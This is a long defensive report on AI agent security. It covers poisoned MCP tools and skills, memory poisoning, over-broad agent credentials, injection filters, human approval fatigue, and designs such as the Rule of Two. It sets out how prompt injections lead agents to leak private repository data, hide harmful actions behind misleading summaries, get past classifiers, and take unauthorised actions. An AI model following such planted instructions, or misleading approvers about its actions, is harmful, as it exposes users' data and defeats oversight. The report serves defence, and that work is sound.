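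Etteib and colleagues tested two commercial-grade scanners on 65 malicious skills, and the scanners caught 13 and 10. The researchers' own detector caught 62, but the comparison favours it because they chose the sample from skills their methods had already flagged. It's still worrying that both scanners missed most of the skills, including many that were barely disguised.

### Why a clean scan doesn't settle the matter

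A scan examines a tool or skill at one moment. A tool's description is only the author's account of what it does, and an accurate description can leave out other things the code does. Even a full review of postmark-mcp's code would have found nothing malicious in the first 15 versions. A company using a remote MCP server may have no code to review, and the operator can change the server without publishing a new version.

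Some skills also download part of their content each time they run. One of the five that Palo Alto Networks found offered advice on banks and brokerages. It downloaded a list of about 60 financial products from the publisher's website and had the agent recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without changing the installed skill that a scanner had approved.

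Running a suspicious skill in isolation gives better evidence than reading it. Liu and colleagues planted fake passwords and keys in test environments and recorded whether a skill tried to send them anywhere. A search for suspicious patterns had flagged 4,287 skills, but the test runs and manual review confirmed only 157 as malicious. But each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so a skill that waited for a certain date or user might have seemed harmless.

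Removing a malicious skill may not end the attack. *MalSkillBench* describes one that changed the agent's setup the first time it ran. Every later session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

### How a false memory takes hold

An attacker can get a similar lasting effect without persuading anyone to install software. In memory poisoning, the agent saves false information from a document or web page and relies on it in a later session.

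*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an attacker's text can enter an agent's memory. The simplest is for the text to tell the agent to remember something. Many agents have standing instructions to save anything important, so a plausible false statement may be enough. When a long session fills the context, the agent may summarise it and save the summary, with the attacker's claim included. Some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, which could preserve a harmful step.

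The entry then stays in storage until a later request seems related to it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a false memory that the user always wants exported files sent to a particular web address. If the user asks the agent to export a sales report weeks later, the harness retrieves the memory and the agent sends the report to the attacker. By then the malicious document is no longer in the context, and the entry looks to the model like something the user once said.

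The saved entry may not contain the attacker's original words. As *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) notes, an agent may shorten or rewrite information before saving it. An investigator who searches the agent's memory for a sentence from the malicious document could find nothing.

A shared document collection carries much the same risk. If an agent answers questions from a company wiki, anyone who can edit the wiki can put a false fact in the agent's answers, similar to the false corrections in the tests with industrial paperwork.

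### How often memory poisoning works

Pulipaka and colleagues tested each stage of the attack separately. They made 700 attempts to plant a false memory by hiding instructions in ordinary material such as news articles, legal filings and code. GPT-5.5 saved the memory in up to 99.8% of attempts and Kimi K2.6 in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 false memories in the 200 attempts meant to change an agent's later actions.

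A saved memory does harm only if the harness retrieves it and the model acts on it. The chance of a complete attack is therefore the chance of saving the memory, times the chance of retrieving it once saved, times the chance of acting on it once retrieved. If those chances were 95%, 70% and 75%, about half of the attacks would succeed. In the experiment, once the harness had retrieved a false memory, agents took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. When a separate program managed the memories, complete attacks changed the assistant's answers in 41% to 74% of tests. These attacks led to harmful actions in up to 66% of tests where the later task was close to the memory's subject.

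These rates apply to a skilled attacker. The researchers used a language model to improve the wording of the attack over many rounds and to rewrite false memories to match likely future questions. But the attacker didn't need access to the user's memories and could reuse the same template in many documents.

Dash and colleagues tested two released agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. On average, the agents saved the false information in 50% of the attacks, and the rate of later use was 41%. Agents that saved and retrieved memories more readily were easier to attack. Both figures come from tests rather than attacks on real users, though Dash and colleagues cite earlier reports of memory poisoning in Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock.

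Hermes can also revise its saved procedures as it uses them. If a procedure with a harmful step runs without an error, the agent treats this as evidence that the procedure works, so each use may entrench the step further.

Sharing one memory store between users creates another risk. One customer might tell a support agent that the company has changed its refund address, and the agent might pass this on to everyone else. Dash and colleagues didn't test shared stores, but an earlier attack called MINJA let someone who could only send queries to an agent plant entries in its memory. Chu reports that these attempts succeeded 98.2% of the time, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that the original tests mostly used idealised settings.

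### Controlling tools and skills

A company first needs an inventory of the tools and skills its agents use. For each one, it should record the publisher, version, source, approver and what the tool or skill can access. Koi points out that developers often install MCP servers themselves, so the servers don't appear in any list the security team keeps. After a case like postmark-mcp, the team can use the inventory to find which machines to clean and which passwords may have leaked, though listing a tool doesn't make it safe. If the harness blocks anything that isn't in the inventory, employees also can't install a lookalike without review.

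Pinning a version keeps the harness on the approved version until someone approves another. A company that had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 wouldn't have received the malicious line. Waiting two weeks before each update would also have worked, because Koi published its report after eight days. But pinning also delays security fixes, and waiting helps only if someone else finds the problem in time. Neither measure controls a remote server or a skill that downloads new content when it runs.

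For remote servers, the harness can save each approved tool description and compare it with the current one before every session. It should fetch the current one with the agent's own credentials, since the server may give other accounts a different list. If anything has changed, the harness should block the tool until a person reviews the difference. This catches a newly poisoned description, but not a server that changes its code and keeps the same description. Frequent harmless edits could also lead reviewers to approve changes without reading them.

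Monitoring what a tool does can catch some attacks that reviews miss. Palo Alto Networks recommends comparing a skill's network connections with its documentation and investigating any that don't match. That might expose a skill that sends keys to an unknown server, but it could easily have missed postmark-mcp, which was supposed to send email and stole messages by adding an extra recipient. Koi therefore advised users to search their email logs for the developer's address. Running skills in a sandbox can reduce the damage from undetected malicious ones.

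### Controlling memory

The most useful addition to a memory is a provenance label, a record of where the information came from. Dash and colleagues found no robust way of tracking this in current systems. The harness should add the label when the agent saves the entry, because a model that has read several sources together can't reliably identify which one a claim came from. If a summary combines the user's messages with a web page, the whole entry should get the web page's lower level of trust. This rule may leave a company with very few trusted memories, because most long sessions include some outside material.

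A label also does little if the model can ignore it. Ordinary software can enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking any file transfer or payment whose destination comes from a memory of outside material. The agent could still give bad advice based on a false memory, which is harder to block with a rule.

Dash and colleagues found that prompt injection filters miss false information that looks like an ordinary fact, because it contains no suspicious command. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some defences reduced the number of false memories, but that the benefit varied between models and adaptive attacks could weaken it. In some products, a separate program also saves memories after the conversation, so a check during the conversation may run too early to catch false ones.

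Expiry limits how long a false memory can do harm. But if an agent deletes unconfirmed entries after 30 days, an attack could still succeed on the second day, and the user would lose useful memories too. The harness also shouldn't extend an entry's life just because the agent has used it, or each successful attack would keep the false memory in place for longer.

Giving each user a separate memory store prevents one user's false claim from reaching another. But the agent then can't apply what it learns from one user to the next unless someone reviews the information before adding it to a shared store. Separate stores also don't protect a user whose own agent reads a malicious document. That user needs a way to inspect and delete saved memories, and the company needs to record each memory's source. Without that record, the company may delete the entry it knows about but leave behind summaries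 or procedures that the agent has already built from it.

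## Agents acting with borrowed permissions

A poisoned tool or a false memory does damage because the agent has access to something the attacker wants. Often the agent logs in as the person who started it and can open everything that person can, whatever the task.

### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and could choose the file where it wrote debugging output. Tymshare let the compiler write to any file in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics in a file there. The directory also held the company's billing records. One customer chose the billing file for the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to change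 that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy found it hard to say what the compiler should have checked. It couldn't block writes to every file in its own directory, because some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. A list of forbidden file names would need a new entry whenever someone added a sensitive file. The code was correct when written and became unsafe only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

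The compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one it was using for a particular request. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing records could not provide a capability for them.

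An agent that works under its user's account has much the same weakness. It takes requests from the user and, in practice, from whatever it reads, but it uses the user's authority for all of them. If a stranger's text leads it to request a confidential file, the file server checks that the user may open the file and sends it. Tymshare's compiler had this weakness even though it had no judgement to manipulate, so a model with better judgement is only part of the answer. The company also has to change what authority the agent uses for each request.

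### Why the logs look normal

Many companies give agents a person's login because it's the quickest way to get them working. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this lets the agent impersonate the user and weakens non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out an action.

Suppose a developer opens 40 private files on an ordinary day, and an injected instruction makes the developer's agent open one more. The log shows 41 files opened under the developer's name. The password was correct, the account had permission, and the developer often uses these files. An investigator can't tell from this record which requests came from the agent, let alone which one came from the attacker.

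Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries published joint guidance on AI agents in May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) treats privilege and accountability as separate risks. TechInformed reports that the guidance includes a confused-deputy scenario and warns that legitimate-looking logs may delay detection.

### A public issue and private repositories

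In May 2025 Invariant Labs demonstrated the problem with an agent that used GitHub's MCP server. The agent's token covered all of the user's repositories, public and private. The researchers posted an issue containing malicious instructions in a public repository. When the user asked the agent to look through the open issues, it read the planted one, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a public pull request. The leaked details included the user's salary.

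Every request came from a genuine agent with a valid token. The fault was that the token gave the agent too much access, since the user's request needed only one public repository. Invariant, which sold security tools, set up the demonstration itself, and one demonstration can't establish a success rate. But the setup it tested, with one token for everything a developer owns, was ordinary.

### An email address in place of a login

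CVE-2025-12420, a flaw in how ServiceNow verified users' identities, let someone with no account act as another user by supplying that user's email address. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, who also found the risky Now Assist defaults, discovered the flaw.

ServiceNow let outside services send messages to its chatbot and agents, but every customer's installation used the same secret to identify such a service. The software then linked the incoming message to a user's account by email address alone, without asking for a password or a second login factor. An attacker could therefore pose as a trusted service and claim to speak for an administrator. In AppOmni's demonstration, one of ServiceNow's own agents then created a new account with administrator rights.

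A flaw in ServiceNow let an attacker send an AI agent what looked like an administrator's request, which the agent carried out with the administrator's permissions. The attack didn't depend on the agent misreading anything. ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and fixed it in October 2025, and AppOmni published the details in January 2026.

### One vendor's tokens

In August 2025 attackers used stolen tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot owned by the software company Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept sales and support records. Drift held tokens that let it access those accounts without a new login.

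Google's threat intelligence team reported that between 8 and 18 August, attackers used Drift's tokens to export data from many customers' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations might be affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

The attackers used bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, so they didn't need to manipulate the chatbot or find a flaw in Salesforce. A customer could have secured its own systems carefully and still lost data through a vendor it had connected months earlier.

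### From a borrowed login to a token for one task

The remedy is to stop lending the agent a person's whole login. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this with existing standards, mainly OAuth 2.0, which lets a person give a program limited access without telling it a password. The request from the GitHub demonstration shows how the steps fit together. A developer asks an agent to summarise the open issues in a public repository. The example assumes that the company's repository service supports all the necessary checks.

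First, the agent needs its own identity. Before the task starts, the company's identity system checks the agent's software and the machine it runs on, then gives the agent a unique identifier and a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key. Like any other credential, this one stays out of the model's context. Kasselman and colleagues reject fixed API keys as agent credentials because they don't prove who is using them and companies find them hard to replace.

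The developer then has to sign in to an authorisation server, which issues access tokens, and approve the access. The sign-in proves who the developer is, preferably with a passkey or another method that resists phishing. ServiceNow's email check did not provide this proof. The server then sends the agent's software a code. The software proves the agent's own identity and exchanges the code for a token.

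Next, the software exchanges that token for a narrower one. OpenAI recommends starting with a task token tied to both the agent and the user, then exchanging it for short-lived credentials that each cover a particular resource and action. In this example, the final token might contain the following information.

| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| client_id | The coding agent | Identifies who is making the request |
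| sub | The developer | Identifies the person the agent is working for |
| aud | The repository service | Tells other services not to accept the token |
| scope | Read issues in the public repository | Limits what the agent can do |
| exp | Ten minutes after issue | Sets when the token stops working |

In the fourth step, the repository service checks each request against the token. It allows the request for the list of issues and sends the list. One issue contains an injection, and the agent requests a file from a private repository. The service refuses because the token doesn't cover that repository, even though the developer could open the file themselves. It logs the refusal with both the agent's and the developer's names, so the security team can investigate.

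This comes close to Hardy's remedy, because the task comes with its own permissions rather than all of the developer's. The same principle applies to the internal programs behind the service. If one program passes the agent's token to the next, someone who finds the token in a log could use it for a different request. The IETF draft recommends exchanging it for a transaction token, which works only for one transaction with fixed details, so someone who stole the token for a $40 payment couldn't use it to send $4,000.

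The token expires after ten minutes, but the security team may need to end the access sooner. OpenAI points out that stopping a task and revoking its authority are separate operations. Stopping the task may leave a valid token with another service, and revoking the token doesn't stop work already under way. The team therefore has to do both and check that they worked.

These steps don't make the agent immune to manipulation. If the developer had asked it to compare the public issues with private code, its token would have covered both repositories, and an injection might still have caused a leak. Preventing that requires limits on where the agent can send data.

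Better identification of agents also doesn't show why an agent acted. The minimum log fields required by the IETF draft include the agent, the user, the resource, the requested action and the decision, but not the text that led to the request. OpenAI's list includes the relevant context, with sensitive content removed or reduced. An investigator looking for a prompt injection would also need that context.

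### Where the standards stand

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues began as an individual proposal from employees of six companies, including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and the identity company Okta. The IETF's working group on the identity of software workloads has since adopted it, and by 9 September 2026 a working-group draft had replaced it. As with Web Bot Auth, adoption doesn't make the draft a standard.

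The proposal doesn't invent a new protocol. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an article by one of the draft's co-authors, argues that the parts already exist and that companies mainly lack a guide to combining them. This is mostly right for a company that controls its own agents and systems, since OAuth is already widely used. But minutes from the IETF working group's July meeting show that several parts were still unfinished, including the format for workload credentials.

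The minutes also record disagreement about the basic definition. The draft treats every agent as a workload, meaning running software that can have its own identity. One participant opposed adopting the draft at that stage because he thought it confused its definitions, and another doubted that every agent was a workload. Several people supported adoption, though at least two appear to have been co-authors.

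*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal from an Anthropic employee, adapts the draft for platforms that run many agents for each customer. A customer's systems would decide once to trust the platform's issuer, and each agent would still have its own identifier, which the platform could never give to another agent.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST (2026) asked the public how companies use agents, which standards they follow, and how to identify, authorise and audit agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference talk scheduled for November, reports more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has posted a summary of the comments on the project's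 page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is still collecting more. It hasn't yet decided whether to build a working demonstration, so companies can't wait for a finished NIST design.

### Tasks whose needs nobody knows in advance

The token in the example was easy to define because the request named one repository. If the developer instead asks the agent to find out why a test is failing, the cause might be in a second repository, a database or a vendor's service. A token that covers all of them recreates the GitHub problem, but with a token for only the first repository, the agent may be unable to finish the task.

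Under the IETF draft, software translates a task into permissions before the agent asks for access, but the method is out of scope. This is a large omission because someone still has to decide what an agent may do when told to "find out why the test is failing". If a model decides, it should do so before the agent reads any outside material, or an attacker could use that material to influence the permissions as well as the work.

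The agent can also start with little access and request more when it needs it. According to the draft, the authorisation server has to grant that access, for example after the user approves a notification on their phone. Clicking "allow" in the agent's own window isn't enough. The draft describes the existing protocol for such notifications as a poor fit for approvals mid-task. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests learn to approve them without thinking.

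### Long chains of delegation

If an orchestrator's sub-agents all use its credential, every request looks as though the orchestrator made it. At the July IETF meeting, Karthik Rampalli presented a proposal to record each delegation separately. Other participants asked how agents could share a credential that was properly tied to one agent's key, and suggested that OAuth could prevent the sharing. Preventing it would at least force each sub-agent to get its own token.

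Chains between companies are harder because each company usually has its own authorisation server. Under the draft, an agent exchanges its token for a grant that the other company's server accepts, then uses it to get a new token. Both companies must trust the issuer and agree on what the permissions mean. Ideally each exchange reduces the agent's authority, but one participant at the meeting cautioned that this doesn't always happen between companies.

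Some agents also work while their user is asleep or on holiday. They usually rely on a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that gets new access tokens without another login. Anyone who steals a refresh token, and any key needed to use it, can also keep getting new access tokens, so a ten-minute limit on each access token offers less protection than it appears to. Another speaker at the July meeting proposed a way to avoid refresh tokens, but the group hadn't agreed on a solution or on whether it was the right group to develop one.

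### Revoking a token that is already out

A service can often check a signed access token without contacting the server that issued it. This is fast, but the service may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. The service can instead check the token's status with the issuer on each request, which adds a delay and makes every request depend on the issuer being available.

Another option is for the issuer to notify services when it withdraws access. The IETF draft requires a service to stop using old tokens and saved decisions once it receives such a notice, but subscribing to the notices is optional. A company therefore has to find out which of its vendors subscribe. It should also test revocation by withdrawing a token and trying to use it at every service that previously accepted it.

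NIST recommends tying tokens to a cryptographic key, which makes a stolen token less useful because the thief also needs the key. Special hardware can make the key harder to copy, but an attacker who controls the machine where the agent runs may still be able to use the key without copying it.

Revoking an agent's tokens also doesn't recover data that has already been stolen. After the Drift theft, cancelling the chatbot's tokens cut off the attackers' access to Salesforce, but any passwords and keys in the exported records still worked. Each affected customer had to search its records for them and replace each one.

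## How well filters, training and human approval hold up

An attacker who manipulates an agent can misuse even a token limited to one task. To prevent this, a company can add warnings to the context, filter what the agent reads, choose a model trained to resist injections, or have a person approve the agent's actions. All of these guardrails depend on a person or a system judging correctly, and they perform much better in some tests than in others.

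### Written instructions and delimiters

The least burdensome guardrail is extra text in the model's context. The harness can repeat the user's request next to outside material to remind the model of its task. It can also mark where that material begins and ends to separate it from instructions, which is called spotlighting. Both methods add little text and remove nothing the agent needs, so they barely slow it down or make it less useful.

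Methods such as spotlighting, which mark untrusted text, leave the decision to the model, which may follow an injection despite the markers. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences and found spotlighting among the less effective. A company might as well use these methods, but it shouldn't give an agent any more access because of them.

### Filters on what the agent reads

An input filter is usually a small model that checks each email, web page or tool result for injections before the agent reads it. If the filter flags something, the harness can block the text, remove the suspicious part or add a warning. Claude Code adds a warning to be suspicious of the material and focus on the user's request, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. With this approach, a false alarm does little harm because the agent still gets the text, but the protection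 depends on the model following the warning.

Blocking or removing text doesn't depend on the model, but it can make the agent much less useful. Ma and colleagues tested two filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, on agents that weren't under attack. Either filter cut the share of tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half, because it removed harmless text that the agents needed.

### Why fixed tests overstate protection

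Most published tests of these defences are static, meaning they use a fixed list of attacks. A filter can do well on such a test by recognising the wording of the listed attacks. A real attacker can change the wording, so a better test uses adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence.

Ma and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on ten defences, of which two add text to the context, four are filters and four limit what the agent can do. They first used a standard attack from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for testing agents, and then had a language model revise attacks over six rounds. The model could check whether an attack had worked, but not which defence the agent was using.

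On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter blocked every static attack, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Switching from static to adaptive attacks also raised the success rate from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, another filter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against ProtectAI.

PIGuard still helped, since 52.4% of the adaptive attacks succeeded when the agent had no defence. GPT-4o-mini is also an old, small model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which resists injections better, only 4.6% of the adaptive attacks got past PIGuard. But a company relying on the static result would have expected no successful attacks on either model.

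A static test can also make a filter look effective when the model itself is resisting the attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the static attack only 0.3% of the time without any defence, so even a useless filter would have seemed to work almost perfectly.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

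How well a filter works also depends on the user's request. Some tasks in *AutoDojo* let outside material determine what the agent should do, for example by asking it to complete everything on a to-do list. In these tasks, 54.2% of the adaptive attacks got past PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified the action and all its details. An attacker's to-do entry can look like any other, so a filter may have nothing suspicious to detect. Employees can reduce the risk by giving more specific instructions, but then they must do more of the work themselves.

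### Models trained to resist injections

Developers can also train a model to stick to the user's request when it reads an injection. A company that chooses such a model gets this protection without adding another check that slows the agent down. Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, but these refusals don't have to increase as resistance to injections improves. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 resists injections better than any earlier Haiku model. In a separate test, it wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests, down from 3.05% for Haiku 4.5.

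Some newer models resist prompt injection much better than earlier ones. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that attacks on a browser agent without additional safeguards succeeded 3.70% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 31.5% against Opus 4.8. With the safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But the rate without safeguards was 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5, so a company has to check the specific model it plans to use.

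The differences between developers are even larger. Gray Swan, the company that hosted the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, now publishes its test results for many models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, while Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did so 94.3% of the time. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in a public contest of 24 models in November 2026, the share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%, depending on the model. Choosing a resistant model may therefore protect a company more than adding a filter to a weak one.

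A model that resists injections can still comply with a dishonest user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the document. But in tests of coding and computer use, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

### What an imperfect filter is worth

A filter that misses some attacks can still make an attacker's work harder. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, compares several models with and without the company's injection filters. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The table shows the results with reasoning mode on.

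| Model | Successful attempts without filters | Successful attempts with filters | Scenarios with a success, without filters | Scenarios with a success, with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

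For Fable 5.1, the filters cut the share of successful attempts by 78% but the number of scenarios with at least one success by only 42%, so they help most against someone who gets only a few tries. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact task or make hundreds of attempts unnoticed. But Gray Swan had trained its attacker against earlier Claude models and didn't retrain it for the new ones, so someone who prepared for the current models might do better.

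At these average rates, an attacker would need about 11 attempts per success against Fable 5.1 without filters and about 49 with them. For Opus 5, filters raise the number from about 37 to about 256. But sending another email costs almost nothing, so the extra attempts matter mainly because they give the company more chances to notice the attack.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and with probability d the company notices it and blocks the attacker for good. Otherwise, the attacker tries again. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being blocked is p / (p + d). If d is 10%, the attacker has a 48% chance against Fable 5.1 without filters and 17% with them. If nobody responds to the alarms, d is zero and a persistent attacker eventually succeeds with or without filters.

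*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, ranks the safeguards of four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably.

The cost argument is weaker when one success could cause permanent damage. Willison (2026) accepts that training has made injections much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent if an injection could do irreversible harm. He argues that even 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, also thinks it is impossible to prevent injections in general, though he thinks developers are getting much better at blocking them in specific cases.

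### People who approve by habit

Human approval should catch what the model and the filters miss, but only if the person reads each request carefully. People who receive dozens of requests a day often don't.

In an earlier article, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But many users avoid some or all of the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking.

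Anthropic tested people's attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise. During each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the commands. The testers rejected only six of the 116 it missed, so having them review everything it allowed would have added almost no protection.

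Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command, so they may have been less careful than someone protecting a real customer database. Still, the drop in attention over a session supports NIST's warning about sending people too many requests.

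Approval requests also slow people down. At business customers that adopted auto mode, people who chose to use it completed about 25% more pull requests, though they may already have been more productive.

In an earlier test on 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. When the classifier missed a case, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for important infrastructure.

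### What an approver should see

A manipulated agent can also mislead a careful approver, for example by describing the transfer of a confidential file to an attacker as a routine backup. Dziemian and colleagues found that attackers in the Arena sometimes got an agent to give a final answer that hid its harmful action. When Anthropic gave its classifier the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls, the classifier got worse at catching unauthorised actions, possibly because the agent's account influenced its decisions. Neither experiment measured how people respond to a false summary, but both are good reasons not to let the agent write the summary an approver reads.

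Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's explanations. A human approver should also see the original request next to the exact action. In an example from Anthropic, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared computer system and tried to delete the one with the closest name. The user would probably approve if the screen said only "Cancel your job?", but might notice that the job belonged to a colleague if the screen showed its full name and owner.

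As with payments, ordinary software should fill in this screen. It should show where the agent got important details, such as a file's destination, and whether anyone can undo the action. It should also label any name or description from outside the company, because an attacker may have written it.

But accurate information isn't enough if people don't read it. The testers in Anthropic's experiment saw the text of the dangerous command, and most approved it anyway. A company should therefore write approval requests in plain language and show them only when an action could do serious harm. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security, but they seem to pay more attention when deciding on a whole task.

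### What to ask about a claimed block rate

If a vendor claims that its filter blocks 99% of attacks, a buyer should first ask which attacks the vendor used. Fable 5.1's attack success rate was 0.1% per attempt in a Gray Swan benchmark based on attacks from public competitions, but 9.26% against the automated attacker in the coding test. Opus 5 did worse than Fable 5.1 in the benchmark but better in the coding test.

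Results can also change when the tester updates the attacks. Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts in the July version of the benchmark and 4.8% in the September version, which included new scenarios and attacks. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Segal (2026) report that Alice, which sells AI security products, tested eight leading models on 147 simulated business scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. The most useful test for a buyer resembles the work its agent will do.

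The buyer should also ask how many attempts the attacker made. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the agent operated a graphical interface without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A vendor that reports only the single-attempt result leaves out most of the risk from a persistent attacker.

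It also matters whether the attacks were adapted to a defence, and to which one. In a test of auto mode commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models, and none succeeded. But Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7, so they weren't adapted to the newer models or to auto mode. Even without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against the newer models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test can't show how much protection auto mode adds. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors.

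Finally, the buyer needs the false-alarm rate from the same test and settings, because a filter can block every attack by blocking everything. When attacks are rare, even a low rate can make most alarms false. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an injection, and a filter catches 95% of injections but also flags 1% of harmless documents. In a million documents, it would catch 95 of the 100 injections and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. A buyer can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the filter on the buyer's own documents for a few weeks without blocking anything, then having someone check a sample of what it flagged.

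## Designs that limit what a manipulated agent can do

A security team can also assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and design the agent so that the attacker gains little from doing so. This usually means giving the agent less freedom.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read the attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out. EchoLeak depended on all three, and GitHub's MCP server combined them in a single tool.

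The third property is the hardest to remove completely. An agent can leak data by calling an outside service, loading an image or giving the user a link to click, because the web address can contain the stolen data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta recommends that an agent be able to do at most two of three things in one session: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and make changes or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

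An email assistant that reads incoming mail from anyone, searches the user's old mail and sends replies has the full trifecta and also breaks Meta's rule. If the company stops it from sending anything but still lets it delete messages, it no longer has the trifecta, because the data can't get out. It still breaks Meta's rule, because deleting a message is a change. Meta's rule is stricter for a good reason, since an injection could make the assistant delete the notice of a contract deadline.

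The company can satisfy Meta's rule in three ways, and each leaves some harm possible.

| What the assistant lacks | How it works | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Free use of email | It reads everything, but sends only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft | A false summary, or a harmful draft that the person approves out of habit |
| Private data | It reads and answers strangers' mail from an account with nothing confidential in it | Spam or phishing from the company's own address |
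| Untrusted input | It reads only mail from trusted senders | Instructions from a trusted sender whose account an attacker has taken over |

Meta says an injection has no meaningful impact in the version without private data. That seems optimistic for an assistant that can write to anyone, though Meta lists spam and misinformation among the harms its rule doesn't cover.

An agent can also switch from one setup to another. In Meta's example, an agent first researches something on the web without access to private data, then permanently loses its outside connection before it opens internal systems. It has to lose the connection first because the text from the web is still in its context.

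### Fixing the plan first

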